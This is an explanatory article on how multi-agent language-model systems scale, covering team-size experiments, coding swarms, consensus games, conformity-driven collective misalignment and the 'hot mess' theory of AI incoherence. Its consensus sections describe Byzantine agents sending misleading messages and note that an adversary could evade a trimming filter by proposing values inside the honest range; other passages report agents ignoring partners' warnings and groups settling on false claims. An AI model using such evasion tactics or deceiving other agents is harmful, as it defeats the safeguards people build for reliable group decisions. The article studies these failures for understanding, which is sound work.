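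Their counts of factual errors are easier to interpret. Independent teams made 4.6% more errors than single agents, while teams whose members communicated made 22.7% fewer on average. By this measure an orchestrator removes some mistakes, so a factor of 4.4 does not mean that it multiplies them.

Extra links between agents also reduced some types of error and introduced others. Single agents left out necessary information they had already found in roughly 16% to 25% of cases. Centralised teams did so in 8%, because the orchestrator combined the workers' results. Misread messages and conflicts over who does what, which can't occur with a single agent, affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which have an orchestrator but also let workers message each other directly. Adding those direct messages created more errors than it caught.

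The two versions of the study differ on whether the trace-based factor helps to predict performance. The preprint reports no significant effect for the factor by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332), but a significant one in combination with single-agent success (p = 0.030 in the stricter test). One paragraph of the preprint says that this result survives the test, but the next says that only single-agent success does. The journal abstract presents the effect as the study's second finding.

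The evidence for this effect is thin in either version. The researchers tested 19 coefficients, and about one in 20 coefficients with no real effect will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. After they corrected for this, three effects remained significant, and the error amplification effect was not one of them. The factor also has one value per arrangement, the same on all six benchmarks. With only five arrangements, it is hard to separate its effect from that of anything else that differs between them.

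### From one agent to nine

Most of the 260 configurations compare one agent with a small team. In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues tested one, three, five, seven and nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and weaker model, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked earlier, and centralised teams gained little beyond five agents.

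They also estimated how the amount of work grows. If n is the number of agents, the total number of turns is approximately

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling the number of agents in a large team would therefore multiply the turns by about 3.3, while the number of pairs of agents would roughly quadruple. The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with a measured 7 for a single agent. If the total budget stays fixed, each turn gets a smaller share of it as agents are added.

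The researchers conclude from this that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents. But the formula is based on averages from systems of at most four agents, so the figures for six and ten are extrapolations. Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven agents, which suggests that the limit is not so strict.

Two other studies from 2026 varied the number of agents and also recorded how much the results changed between runs. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench and added agents with new roles. The team of three had one agent to solve the task, one to test the solution and one to summarise the work. The team of five added an explorer and a final approver. The team of seven also split the solving between a planner and a worker and added an agent to refine the result.

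| Agents | Tasks solved, GPT-5 mini | Tasks solved, GPT-5 nano | Consistency, GPT-5 mini | Output tokens, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 9.7% | 42% | 1× |
| 3 | 34.1% | 9.0% | 46% | 2× |
| 5 | 34.8% | 10.5% | 36% | 2.4× |
| 7 | 31.5% | 10.5% | 46% | 4.2× |

Consistency here is the share of tasks a system solved in every run, out of those it solved at least once. It stayed below half at every team size, with no clear trend. The dip at five agents may be partly an artefact, because that team had five runs instead of the usual three. If its figure covers all five, the team had to solve a task five times rather than three for it to count as consistent. For GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, consistency was 11% with one or three agents and 5% with five or seven.

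The gains in accuracy are modest relative to the spread between runs. GPT-5 mini passed 51.4% of individual tests alone and 54.3% in a team of five, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.3 to 3.7 points. The larger teams also used more tokens, which could explain a gain of this size even if teamwork didn't help.

The team of seven's performance fell mainly because it ran out of time. Terminal-Bench stops an agent that takes too long, which happened on about three tasks per run for the single agent and about 50 for the team of seven. The team might have done better with a longer limit, but people often have deadlines in practice too.

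The agents added to check the work did little checking. With GPT-5 mini, the approver in the five-agent team sent work back in at most 19 of 257 attempts. Sander and colleagues suspect that the approver had little reason to object once the solver and tester agreed, and they recommend instructing such agents to look for faults. Changing the model affected performance far more than changing the team did. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the same five roles solved 71.5% of tasks.

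*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested every number of agents from one to eight. The agents were copies of one model with different personalities and areas of expertise. They took turns in a three-round discussion, each reading everything written before, and then the first agent gave the group's answer. The questions came mainly from six subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

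With Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy in formal logic fell from 59% for one agent to 25% for eight, which is what guessing would give. In philosophy it fell from 94% for one agent to 61% for four, then rose to 75% for eight. Neither curve matches the researchers' summary of their results as a rise followed by a fall. The smaller models they tested, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, got worse as the number of agents grew.

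One discussion shows how a group can fail at a problem that each member could probably solve. The agents had to find which of the numbers 0 to 4 satisfied an equation. One agent correctly found that 0 did, and another that 1 did not. An agent then tried 2 but put it into a different equation, and none of the others noticed. No agent tried 3 or 4, so the group answered only 0 and missed the other solution, 4.

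Scores often varied more between runs as agents were added. In formal logic, a single agent got the same score in all three runs, while a group of five had a standard deviation of 12.7 percentage points. Scores sometimes became consistent again in larger groups, but Li and colleagues call this "pseudo-stability" because those groups had become consistently wrong.

All these figures are rough because each subject had only 17 questions. One question is worth about six points, and the share of heads in 17 coin tosses would vary by about 12 points from run to run. The small sample also weakens a useful check in which the researchers added filler text so that groups of every size read the same amount. With Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy in abstract algebra still peaked at four agents, at 73%, and fell to 65% with eight. If the drop is real, long transcripts are not the whole problem, but it amounts to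 four answers out of 51.

Performance peaked at different numbers of agents in these studies, and in a group-decision game that Shaw describes in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, the best number was 16. There is no reason to expect one right number. Across these studies, the benefit of another agent shrinks and often turns negative within the range that developers commonly use, at least when the agents depend on each other's work.

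### Agents that edit the same code

Programming tasks are a good way to study that dependence because tests can show whether two pieces of work fit together. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), at Stanford and the software company SAP, created 652 such tasks for *CooperBench*. In each task, two agents each add a new feature to the same program. The features are compatible, but the agents usually have to change some of the same code. They work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. They succeed if their changes can be combined and the resulting program passes the tests for both features.

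When two agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote one of two features, they succeeded about 25% of the time. A single agent writing both features succeeded about twice as often. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so the pairs did worse despite having more compute available. This is strong evidence that dividing these tasks hurt performance.

Agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps on communication. This reduced clashes between their edits, but success was about the same when the researchers turned messaging off. The agents agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. In one case, they divided the lines perfectly but never discussed the values that both parts would need.

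The researchers read through 50 failures and attributed 42% to an agent ignoring what its partner had clearly told it, 32% to an agent not doing what it had promised, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. In one example from Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an agent warned that a planned edit would cause a conflict, and its partner replied that it would make the edit anyway.

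Khatua and colleagues also ran a small test with more agents, on 46 tasks that were easier than average. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent brings another feature, as in the main experiment, part of this fall is unavoidable because more features have to work. The table compares the results with two simple models. In one, each agent succeeds or fails independently. In the other, every pair of agents has to produce compatible work, and each pair does so independently.

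| Agents | Pairs | Measured success | Predicted from agents | Predicted from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 46.5% | 57% | 32% |
| 4 | 6 | 30.0% | 47% | 10% |

Measured success dropped faster than the extra features alone would explain, so interactions did some harm, but much more slowly than it would if every pair were a separate chance of failure. The tasks were few and came from only three sets of features, so this is only weak evidence of how harmful interactions grow.

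The agents in CooperBench could not see each other's files and ran on models from 2025. In 2026, Anthropic tested much larger groups, using several generations of its own models. It gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. To change the shared code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed edit that takes effect only when someone merges it.

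Agents merged a smaller share of their pull requests as swarms grew, and the drop was steep for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Giving the agents fixed roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

The newer models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work even in large swarms, largely because the agents avoided each other. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on, so there was little to conflict with. The agents arrived at this modularity themselves. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the experiment, both shared files substantially and merged most of its changes.

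With the task and group size held constant, the effect of adding agents depended on the model, so a result like CooperBench's may not last long. The Stanford researchers think the problem is solvable, but they expect it to take training in cooperation and not just better instructions.

Merged changes measure coordination, not the quality of the game. Every swarm produced a bad game, with a confusing interface and rules that were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, which adding agents could not fix because they all shared it.

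### Searching for flaws in parallel

Adding agents looks more promising when they don't have to fit their work together. In another experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked independently, each on an assigned section of code.

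With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, so the swarm found about three times as many per token. But about half of the flaws it found were in parts of the programs that the independent agents were not told to search. In the core code that both groups searched, Anthropic judges the two methods roughly equal per token.

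The swarm did have the advantage of choosing where to search. Its members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and they kept finding new flaws at a steady rate. But 9 of the 21 flaws the independent agents found were not among the swarm's 266, so a company that wanted to find as many as possible would run both.

Neither group had the problems of the game-building swarms, since an agent that overlooks a flaw does not spoil anyone else's work. The experiment shows that 45 agents can work in parallel for a long time without interfering with each other, but not whether 90 would have found twice as many flaws, because Anthropic did not vary the number of agents. The choice of model again made a large difference, as a swarm built on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

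### Ten thousand agents and one proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in three dimensions by developing a singularity in finite time. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. This is the largest group of agents so far to produce a famous result.

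According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents needed 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, their combined running time was about 100 years. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the "millions of dollars", or at least a few hundred dollars per agent.

The run shows that a system of thousands of agents can achieve something without first descending into confusion. Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million possible pairs, and the system still correctly answered one of the hardest questions in mathematics. This result is a counterexample to the claim that interactions inevitably overwhelm a large system, unless the claim is limited to systems that run for much longer than four days.

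Finding a proof is also an unusually forgiving task for a large group of agents, because one correct proof is enough, and mathematicians and proof-checking programs can recognise it. The run is a poor guide to jobs where one agent's mistake can ruin the result, such as running a company's payments.

The run doesn't show whether the number of agents mattered, because there was no smaller run for comparison. If each agent worked alone and had one chance in 10,000 of finding the proof, 10,000 agents would succeed 63% of the time and 100 agents only 1% of the time, so the scale would have been essential. But if each agent had one chance in ten, 50 agents would succeed more than 99% of the time, and nearly all the others would have been unnecessary. The agents may instead have built on each other's partial results, in which case neither calculation applies.

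The model may also explain the proof. OpenAI used an unreleased model it described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and in Sander and colleagues' experiment a better model improved results far more than additional agents did. OpenAI also tried the model on every Millennium problem it believed was still open, so the proof was the one success among several attempts.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of unpublished progress he had made with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and adopted their method. OpenAI denies this, though Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof followed a similar method. If the agents started with a promising approach, they had less to search, and the run would be weaker evidence of what 10,000 agents can discover unaided.

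OpenAI could separate these explanations by running the same model on the same problem with the same total compute, split among 1, 100 or 10,000 agents, and repeating each run several times. Each run would cost millions of dollars, so starting with easier problems would be more practical.

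## Whether larger groups of agents reach agreement

Only one of the 10,000 agents has to write a correct proof. In many other jobs, all the agents have to act on the same decision, such as which version of a plan to carry out or when to switch to a backup server, so the relevant kind of stability is agreement. Experiments on agreement in larger groups seem to contradict each other. In some, agreement becomes rarer as the group grows, while in others larger groups settle on the same answer almost every time.

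### Choosing a number

Berdoz and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 as its opening proposal. In each round, the agents read one another's latest proposals with short justifications, made new proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds of them voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as valid consensus only if every agent then held the same number and that number was one of the opening proposals.

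Of 600 runs in which every agent was honest, 41.6% ended in valid consensus. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16, mostly because more groups ran out of time. This decline is fairly mild. If each agent independently had a fixed chance of agreeing, a 46.6% consensus rate with four agents would imply a rate of only about 5% with 16.

The choice of model mattered much more than the size of the group. Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. When the instructions warned that some agents might be malicious, Qwen3-14B's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1%. Both models are small and come from one family, so the percentages probably don't hold for stronger models.

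Every agent in this game sees every proposal, so a group of any size would agree after one round if each agent adopted the lowest opening number. The agents had no such rule and had to guess which number the others would move to. Larger groups also had more numbers to choose from. On average, 16 agents started with about 14 different proposals, and four agents started with about four.

### What the one-third limit promises

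A Byzantine agent is a group member that may send arbitrary or misleading messages. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), who imagined generals camped around a city. The generals must agree on a plan by messenger, while traitors among them try to prevent it. With N generals and B traitors, a procedure that guarantees agreement exists only if

N ≥ 3B + 1

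so more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal.

Lecture notes from Imperial College London explain why three generals can't guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order "attack", but the second reports an order to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and the first can't tell which. The first has to attack, because the commander might be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and ordered the second lieutenant to retreat, the second retreats by the same reasoning, so the two loyal officers do different things.

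A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant now has three reports of the order, one direct and two second-hand, and follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each of the others still has two true reports. If the commander sends "attack" to two of them and "retreat" to the third, all three receive two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", so they all attack.

By this condition, adding agents can make a group more robust. A group of four can tolerate one Byzantine member, and a group of 16 can tolerate five. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of turning Byzantine, a group of four exceeds its limit about 5% of the time and a group of 16 only about 0.3%. The benefit disappears if the agents are copies that all turn Byzantine at once. Larger groups do worse if each agent's chance of turning Byzantine is above one-third.

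If the condition is met, a suitable procedure exists, provided that messages arrive reliably and the receiver knows who sent them. Agents following their own judgement may still not use such a procedure, and the group's decision may not be a good one. The limit also depends on traitors being able to misreport what others told them. If the generals can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, the loyal ones can agree however many traitors there are.

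Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. Even one made agreement collapse, although by the condition above eight honest agents can cope with up to three. The Byzantine agents rarely got the others to settle on an invalid number and mostly kept them from finishing. They also had to send the same message to everyone, so they couldn't send conflicting messages, as the traitor does in the three generals problem. The one-third limit therefore doesn't explain these failures.

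### Discarding the extremes

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested whether a classical procedure could help agents agree. They asked 15 honest agents to settle on a whole number from 0 to 50, while Byzantine agents tried to pull some of them toward higher numbers and others toward lower ones. Each run lasted a fixed number of rounds, with no vote on when to stop, and succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number at the end.

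In each round, a filter removed the B lowest and B highest proposals before an agent read them. Suppose five honest agents propose 20, 22, 25, 26 and 30, and two Byzantine agents propose 48 and 49. The average of all seven is 31.4, which is higher than any honest proposal. With B = 2, the filter removes 20, 22, 48 and 49. The remaining values, 25, 26 and 30, average 27.

The surviving values always lie within the range of the honest ones. In this example, a Byzantine value can survive only if at least two other values lie below it and at least two lie above it. Only one of those can come from the other Byzantine agent, so at least one honest value lies on each side.

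When every agent could message every other, the filter raised agreement to about 100%. In one set of tests, with ten runs per condition, groups without the filter agreed in 10% of runs with two Byzantine agents and 30% with four, while groups with the filter agreed in every run. With six or more Byzantine agents, groups without the filter almost never agreed, even after 30 rounds.

The filter also helped when there were no Byzantine agents. In groups of 15 honest agents, discarding the six lowest and six highest values raised agreement from 60% to 100%. Each agent then received only a few values from the middle of the range, so part of the benefit probably comes from giving all the agents the same few similar numbers.

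Anand and Pappas found that the filter kept working even when Byzantine agents made up more than a third of the group. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some adversary could defeat such a group. The Byzantine agents in their tests were easy to stop because they pushed towards extreme values and had no information about the filter. They warn that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing values inside the honest range. They tested only one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and the agents had to agree on only a single number. In a network where only some agents could message each other, most groups agreed without the filter, so it added little.

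The classical guarantee also assumes that each agent moves to an average of the values it reads, and language models don't always do this. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after reading another agent's opinion. When the two clearly disagreed, the model moved further from the other agent in 5% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. In groups of 12 agents, the gap between the most and least confident members grew in 6% to 26% of rounds, which can't happen when every agent averages.

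Many group decisions aren't numbers, so they have no highest and lowest values to discard. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts this kind of filter to language-model agents by having the receiving agent calculate a confidence score for each message, so that a Byzantine agent can't gain influence by declaring itself certain.

### When a majority stops being unanimous

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied a simpler decision between two options, with no reason to prefer either. One agent at a time reads a list of everyone's current choices and then chooses again. Let m be the margin between the two sides as a share of the group, so that m is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for unanimity. For nearly all the models tested, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

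P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly the agents follow the majority. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost always joins the larger side. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet that tend to line up with each other.

Any majority fades away unless β is above 1. When the margin m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so each full round of updates multiplies the margin by roughly β.

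Unanimity needs a stronger majority force, and the requirement rises with the size of the group. At β = 2, the group settles with about 98% of its members on one side. That leaves one dissenter on average in a group of 50, so the group will sometimes be unanimous. In a group of 1,000 it leaves about 21, and they will practically never all come round at once. More generally, an agent in an otherwise unanimous group dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β). The expected number of dissenters is therefore below one only if

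β > (ln N)/2

Agents in larger groups also had a weaker tendency to follow the majority. The researchers estimated that groups stopped reaching unanimity in a reasonable time at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The time needed grew logarithmically with the number of agents below these sizes and exponentially above them.

Newer models may not have such a limit. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement and found that the majority force of Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 did not weaken in longer lists. GPT-4o's did, but not when the prompt included a count of each opinion. Itkin concludes that the older models misread narrow majorities in long lists. However, GPT-4o did equally well at any list length when asked only which opinion was more common. It may be able to count the opinions but fail to do so reliably when choosing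 its own.

In either case, a program that counts the opinions would remove this obstacle. The exact limits are much less certain. Itkin puts GPT-4o's limit at about 900 agents instead of 80, partly because Itkin's definition requires only a lasting majority, not unanimity.

### The naming game

In the experiments described so far, every agent could see the whole group, apart from those on Anand and Pappas's partial network. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that remember only their own last five encounters and whose instructions don't mention a wider population. In each encounter of its naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. The researchers used 11 pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", that are likely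 to reveal social bias.

Calling a language model for every choice in a large population would be very expensive. But an agent with so short a memory can be in only 1,365 states, so the researchers recorded how likely GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B were to pick each word in each state. They then used these probabilities to simulate whole populations for each model. In the cases they checked, the simulations closely matched populations that called the model for every choice. According to a university press release by Shamim Quadir, the simulated populations ranged from two agents to a million.

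The outcome became more predictable as groups grew. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 in practically all. The group size at which the outcome became certain varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Some groups settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". All four models had similar initial preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his".

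Such reversals are possible because an agent's first choice doesn't show how it will react to later events. Suppose agents choose word A 45% of the time at first and word B otherwise. After a match they repeat their word, and after a mismatch they choose A 70% of the time. In the first round, about 20% of agents match on A, 30% match on B and 50% mismatch. A's share of the next choices is then 20% plus 70% of 50%, or 55%, which puts the word that each agent initially favoured less ahead.

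That lead appears more reliably in larger groups. If agents choose independently with a 55% chance of picking A, B still wins about 38% of the time in a group of ten, with ties settled by a coin toss. This falls to 16% with 100 agents and less than 0.1% with 1,000. The arithmetic is the same as for a majority vote, except that neither word is the correct answer.

For very large populations, Flint and colleagues could ignore chance and calculate only the average behaviour, an approach called mean-field theory. If xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k, it changes according to

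dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

The negative term removes agents whose latest encounter changes their memory, and the sum adds agents that arrive in state k. An agent in state i meets one in state j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that this meeting puts the first agent in state k.

The equation has only one outcome for any starting point. The critical size is the population above which chance is too weak to produce a different outcome. This size therefore depends on how strongly the average behaviour favours one word, which explains why it varies so much between models and word pairs.

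A population stops changing when every agent's memory contains only the same one word. The researchers calculated eigenvalues, as May did for ecosystems, to see whether a small disturbance to that agreement would die out. Agreement on the favoured word was usually stable, and agreement on the other word often was too. Agents that start with empty memories then drift towards one of the two. With Llama and the words "less" and "more", neither agreement was stable, and large populations kept using both words.

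### Why the findings differ

The three games define agreement differently and give agents different information.

| | Choosing a number | Following a majority | Naming game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | up to one per agent at the start | two | two |
| What an agent sees | everyone's latest proposal | everyone's current choice | its own last five encounters |
| Test of agreement | same number for all, within 50 rounds | same choice for all | 98% of recent pairs match, within 1,000 rounds |
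| Effect of a larger group | agreement less common | agreement slower, then practically impossible with some models | same word wins more reliably |

In Flint and colleagues' experiments, nearly all groups reached agreement at every size, and the clearest exceptions were large Llama populations, so larger groups did not agree more often. They were more consistent, meaning that repeated runs ended with the same word. Berdoz and colleagues measured whether a group agreed at all. A system could easily show both effects, agreeing less often as it grows but always choosing the same option when it does agree.

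The stopping rules also make large groups look better in one experiment than in the other. Suppose 990 of 1,000 agents always use one word and ten always use the other. About 98% of random pairs match, so the group would pass the naming game's test. It would fail the ETH test, where one honest agent with a different number prevents valid consensus. Whether such a group is stable enough depends on the job. Ten dissenters hardly matter if the agents are choosing a naming style for files, but could do real damage if the agents are deciding which copy of a database to keep.

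### Stable agreement on an unwanted choice

High agreement and high consistency can both be harmful if a group settles on the wrong option. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this by adding a preference h to the formula for following the majority:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. In an evenly split group, each agent chooses its preferred option 60% of the time, and the group tends to move towards that option. But if nearly everyone already supports the other option, the majority force outweighs the preference, and about 96% of the group can remain on the side they don't prefer. At β = 2, this can happen whenever h is below about 0.27. With a stronger preference, the group always returns to the option its members favour.

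A group escapes the trap only if enough agents happen to switch against the majority at around the same time, which is rarer in larger groups. With the values above, the formula implies that every ten additional agents make the average wait about five times as long. A group of 100 would stay trapped more than 2,000 times as long as a group of 50, assuming the majority force doesn't weaken with size.

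The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. With Gemma 3 27B, groups of 50 agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" settled on self-identification. When 90% of the agents started on biological sex classification, nearly all groups stayed there. But when the options were renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups always came to favour renewable energy, even from a very unfavourable start. The share of opinion pairs on which a group can remain trapped was more than 60% for Gemma, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT.

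Temporary pressure can leave a group stuck on a different opinion. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the researchers removed the 35. These agents had made up 41% of the enlarged group. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that theoretical models suggest 10% to 40% is enough to overturn an established convention.

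Resetting the agents would not have helped, because they already kept no memory between choices. Each time, an agent read the majority's opinion and usually adopted it. The resets that Finnveden and colleagues propose for drifting AIs could therefore fail in a group like this, unless the institution also hides the other members' opinions or resets all the members at once.

Flint and colleagues' equations imply a similar risk in the naming game. According to the eigenvalues in the preprint of their study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), agreement on either word was stable for all 11 word pairs with both GPT-4o and Phi-4. A large population that started from scratch would almost always choose the favoured word, but one that had already agreed on the other would tend to keep it.

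In these experiments, "misaligned" means only that a group's choice differs from its members' preference, and neither option has to be bad for people. Dhayalkar's study has a clearer standard because some of the claims its agents judge are false. Dhayalkar simulated populations of 10,000 agents using the measured responses of the eight models, which had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. With four of the models, most populations became confident in false claims.

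The cause was a small bias that accumulated over rounds. A bias that raises the average confidence in a claim by two percentage points per round raises it by 60 points over 30 rounds. Populations of Qwen2.5-7B agents accepted the false claims in 83% of the simulated runs, and groups of 12 agents that called the model directly ended with an average confidence of 73% in those claims. Agents using the smaller Qwen2.5-3B rejected them, so a larger model was not always safer. In the groups of 12, changing the model moved the final confidence in false claims by up to 82 percentage points, while changing the topology moved it by at most 11.

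Dhayalkar suggests testing how pairs of agents respond to known false claims before using a model in a group. The test should reveal a bias that builds up over repeated exchanges. But it could miss the trap that De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found, because an agent may keep its preference when talking to one other agent and still give way to a majority of 49.

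## Whether larger models behave more consistently, alone and together

In many of the group experiments, changing the model affected the results more than changing the number of agents. Larger and newer models usually make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes might be the same on every run or vary between runs, and several copies might or might not work well together. For a single model, stability here means consistency across repeated runs.

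### The hot mess theory

The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Behaviour is coherent if an observer can explain it as the pursuit of one fixed set of goals. Sohl-Dickstein points out that people are apparently the smartest animals, yet they change their goals and sabotage their own plans. He also argues that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones, so more intelligent systems should be harder to direct towards a single goal. This resembles the claim that extra components make a system less stable, but it concerns complexity inside one agent.

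The theory conflicts with a common assumption about AI risk, that a superintelligent system would pursue some goal relentlessly. If the theory is right, failures would look more like industrial accidents than like a machine carrying out a hostile plan.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by asking 14 researchers for their opinions. Some of them drew up a list of 60 organisms, people, organisations and machine-learning models. Five researchers then ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. Among living things, organisations and models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

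The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so it isn't clear what the coherence ranking measured. People may also fail to recognize a goal they don't understand. As Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges, crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and seem less so only because we can explain fewer of their actions.

A less coherent agent can also be more effective. The essay treats effectiveness as roughly an agent's capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 80% to 40%, effectiveness rises from 8 to 40. In the forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter argued that it is more useful to ask how much a system influences its environment.

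Based on the rankings, Sohl-Dickstein also speculated that an organisation's internal rules might let it pursue a goal more coherently than any of its members could alone. If so, a well-organised group of models might be more coherent than one very powerful model.

### Bias, variance and incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

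error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average but scattered.

Two models can make equally large errors of different kinds. Suppose both are right 40% of the time on a question with four options. Model A chooses the same wrong option the other 60% of the time, while model B chooses each of the three wrong options 20% of the time. An answer's error is its squared distance from the right answer, where each answer is a list of four numbers with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. A wrong answer then has an error of 2 and a right one an error of 0.

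| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 40% |
| Model B | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 60% |

The difference affects whether adding copies improves reliability. If many copies vote, the right answer wins for model B, with 40% of the votes against 20% for each wrong one, but a wrong answer wins for model A.

The average of E answers has an error of bias² + variance/E, so averaging can remove at most the share of the error that comes from variance, which is the model's incoherence. Redundancy therefore helps an incoherent model more than one that makes the same mistake every time. The error formula has the same form as the one for correlated forecasters, with the share of error due to bias in place of the correlation.

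Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the error falls. For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which automatic tests a model's code passed in each of 30 runs. If the code passes a test in a share q of the runs, the error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). The incoherence is therefore q, which rises as the error falls.

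Suppose a better model passes the test 90% of the time instead of 50%. Its error falls from 50% to 10% and its variance from 0.25 to 0.09, but its incoherence rises from 50% to 90%. By Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency, the better model is much steadier, scoring 0.64 instead of 0. High incoherence means that when a model fails, it seldom fails in the same way every time, but the model can still behave consistently most of the time.

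Incoherence need not rise as a model improves. For example, if a model always fails certain tests, and a better version always passes half of them and always fails the rest, both versions have zero incoherence.

### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all of which can reason at length before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA (difficult science) and MMLU (general knowledge), software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to almost every question.

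Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, in every task and for all the leading models tested. When asked an open-ended question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent.

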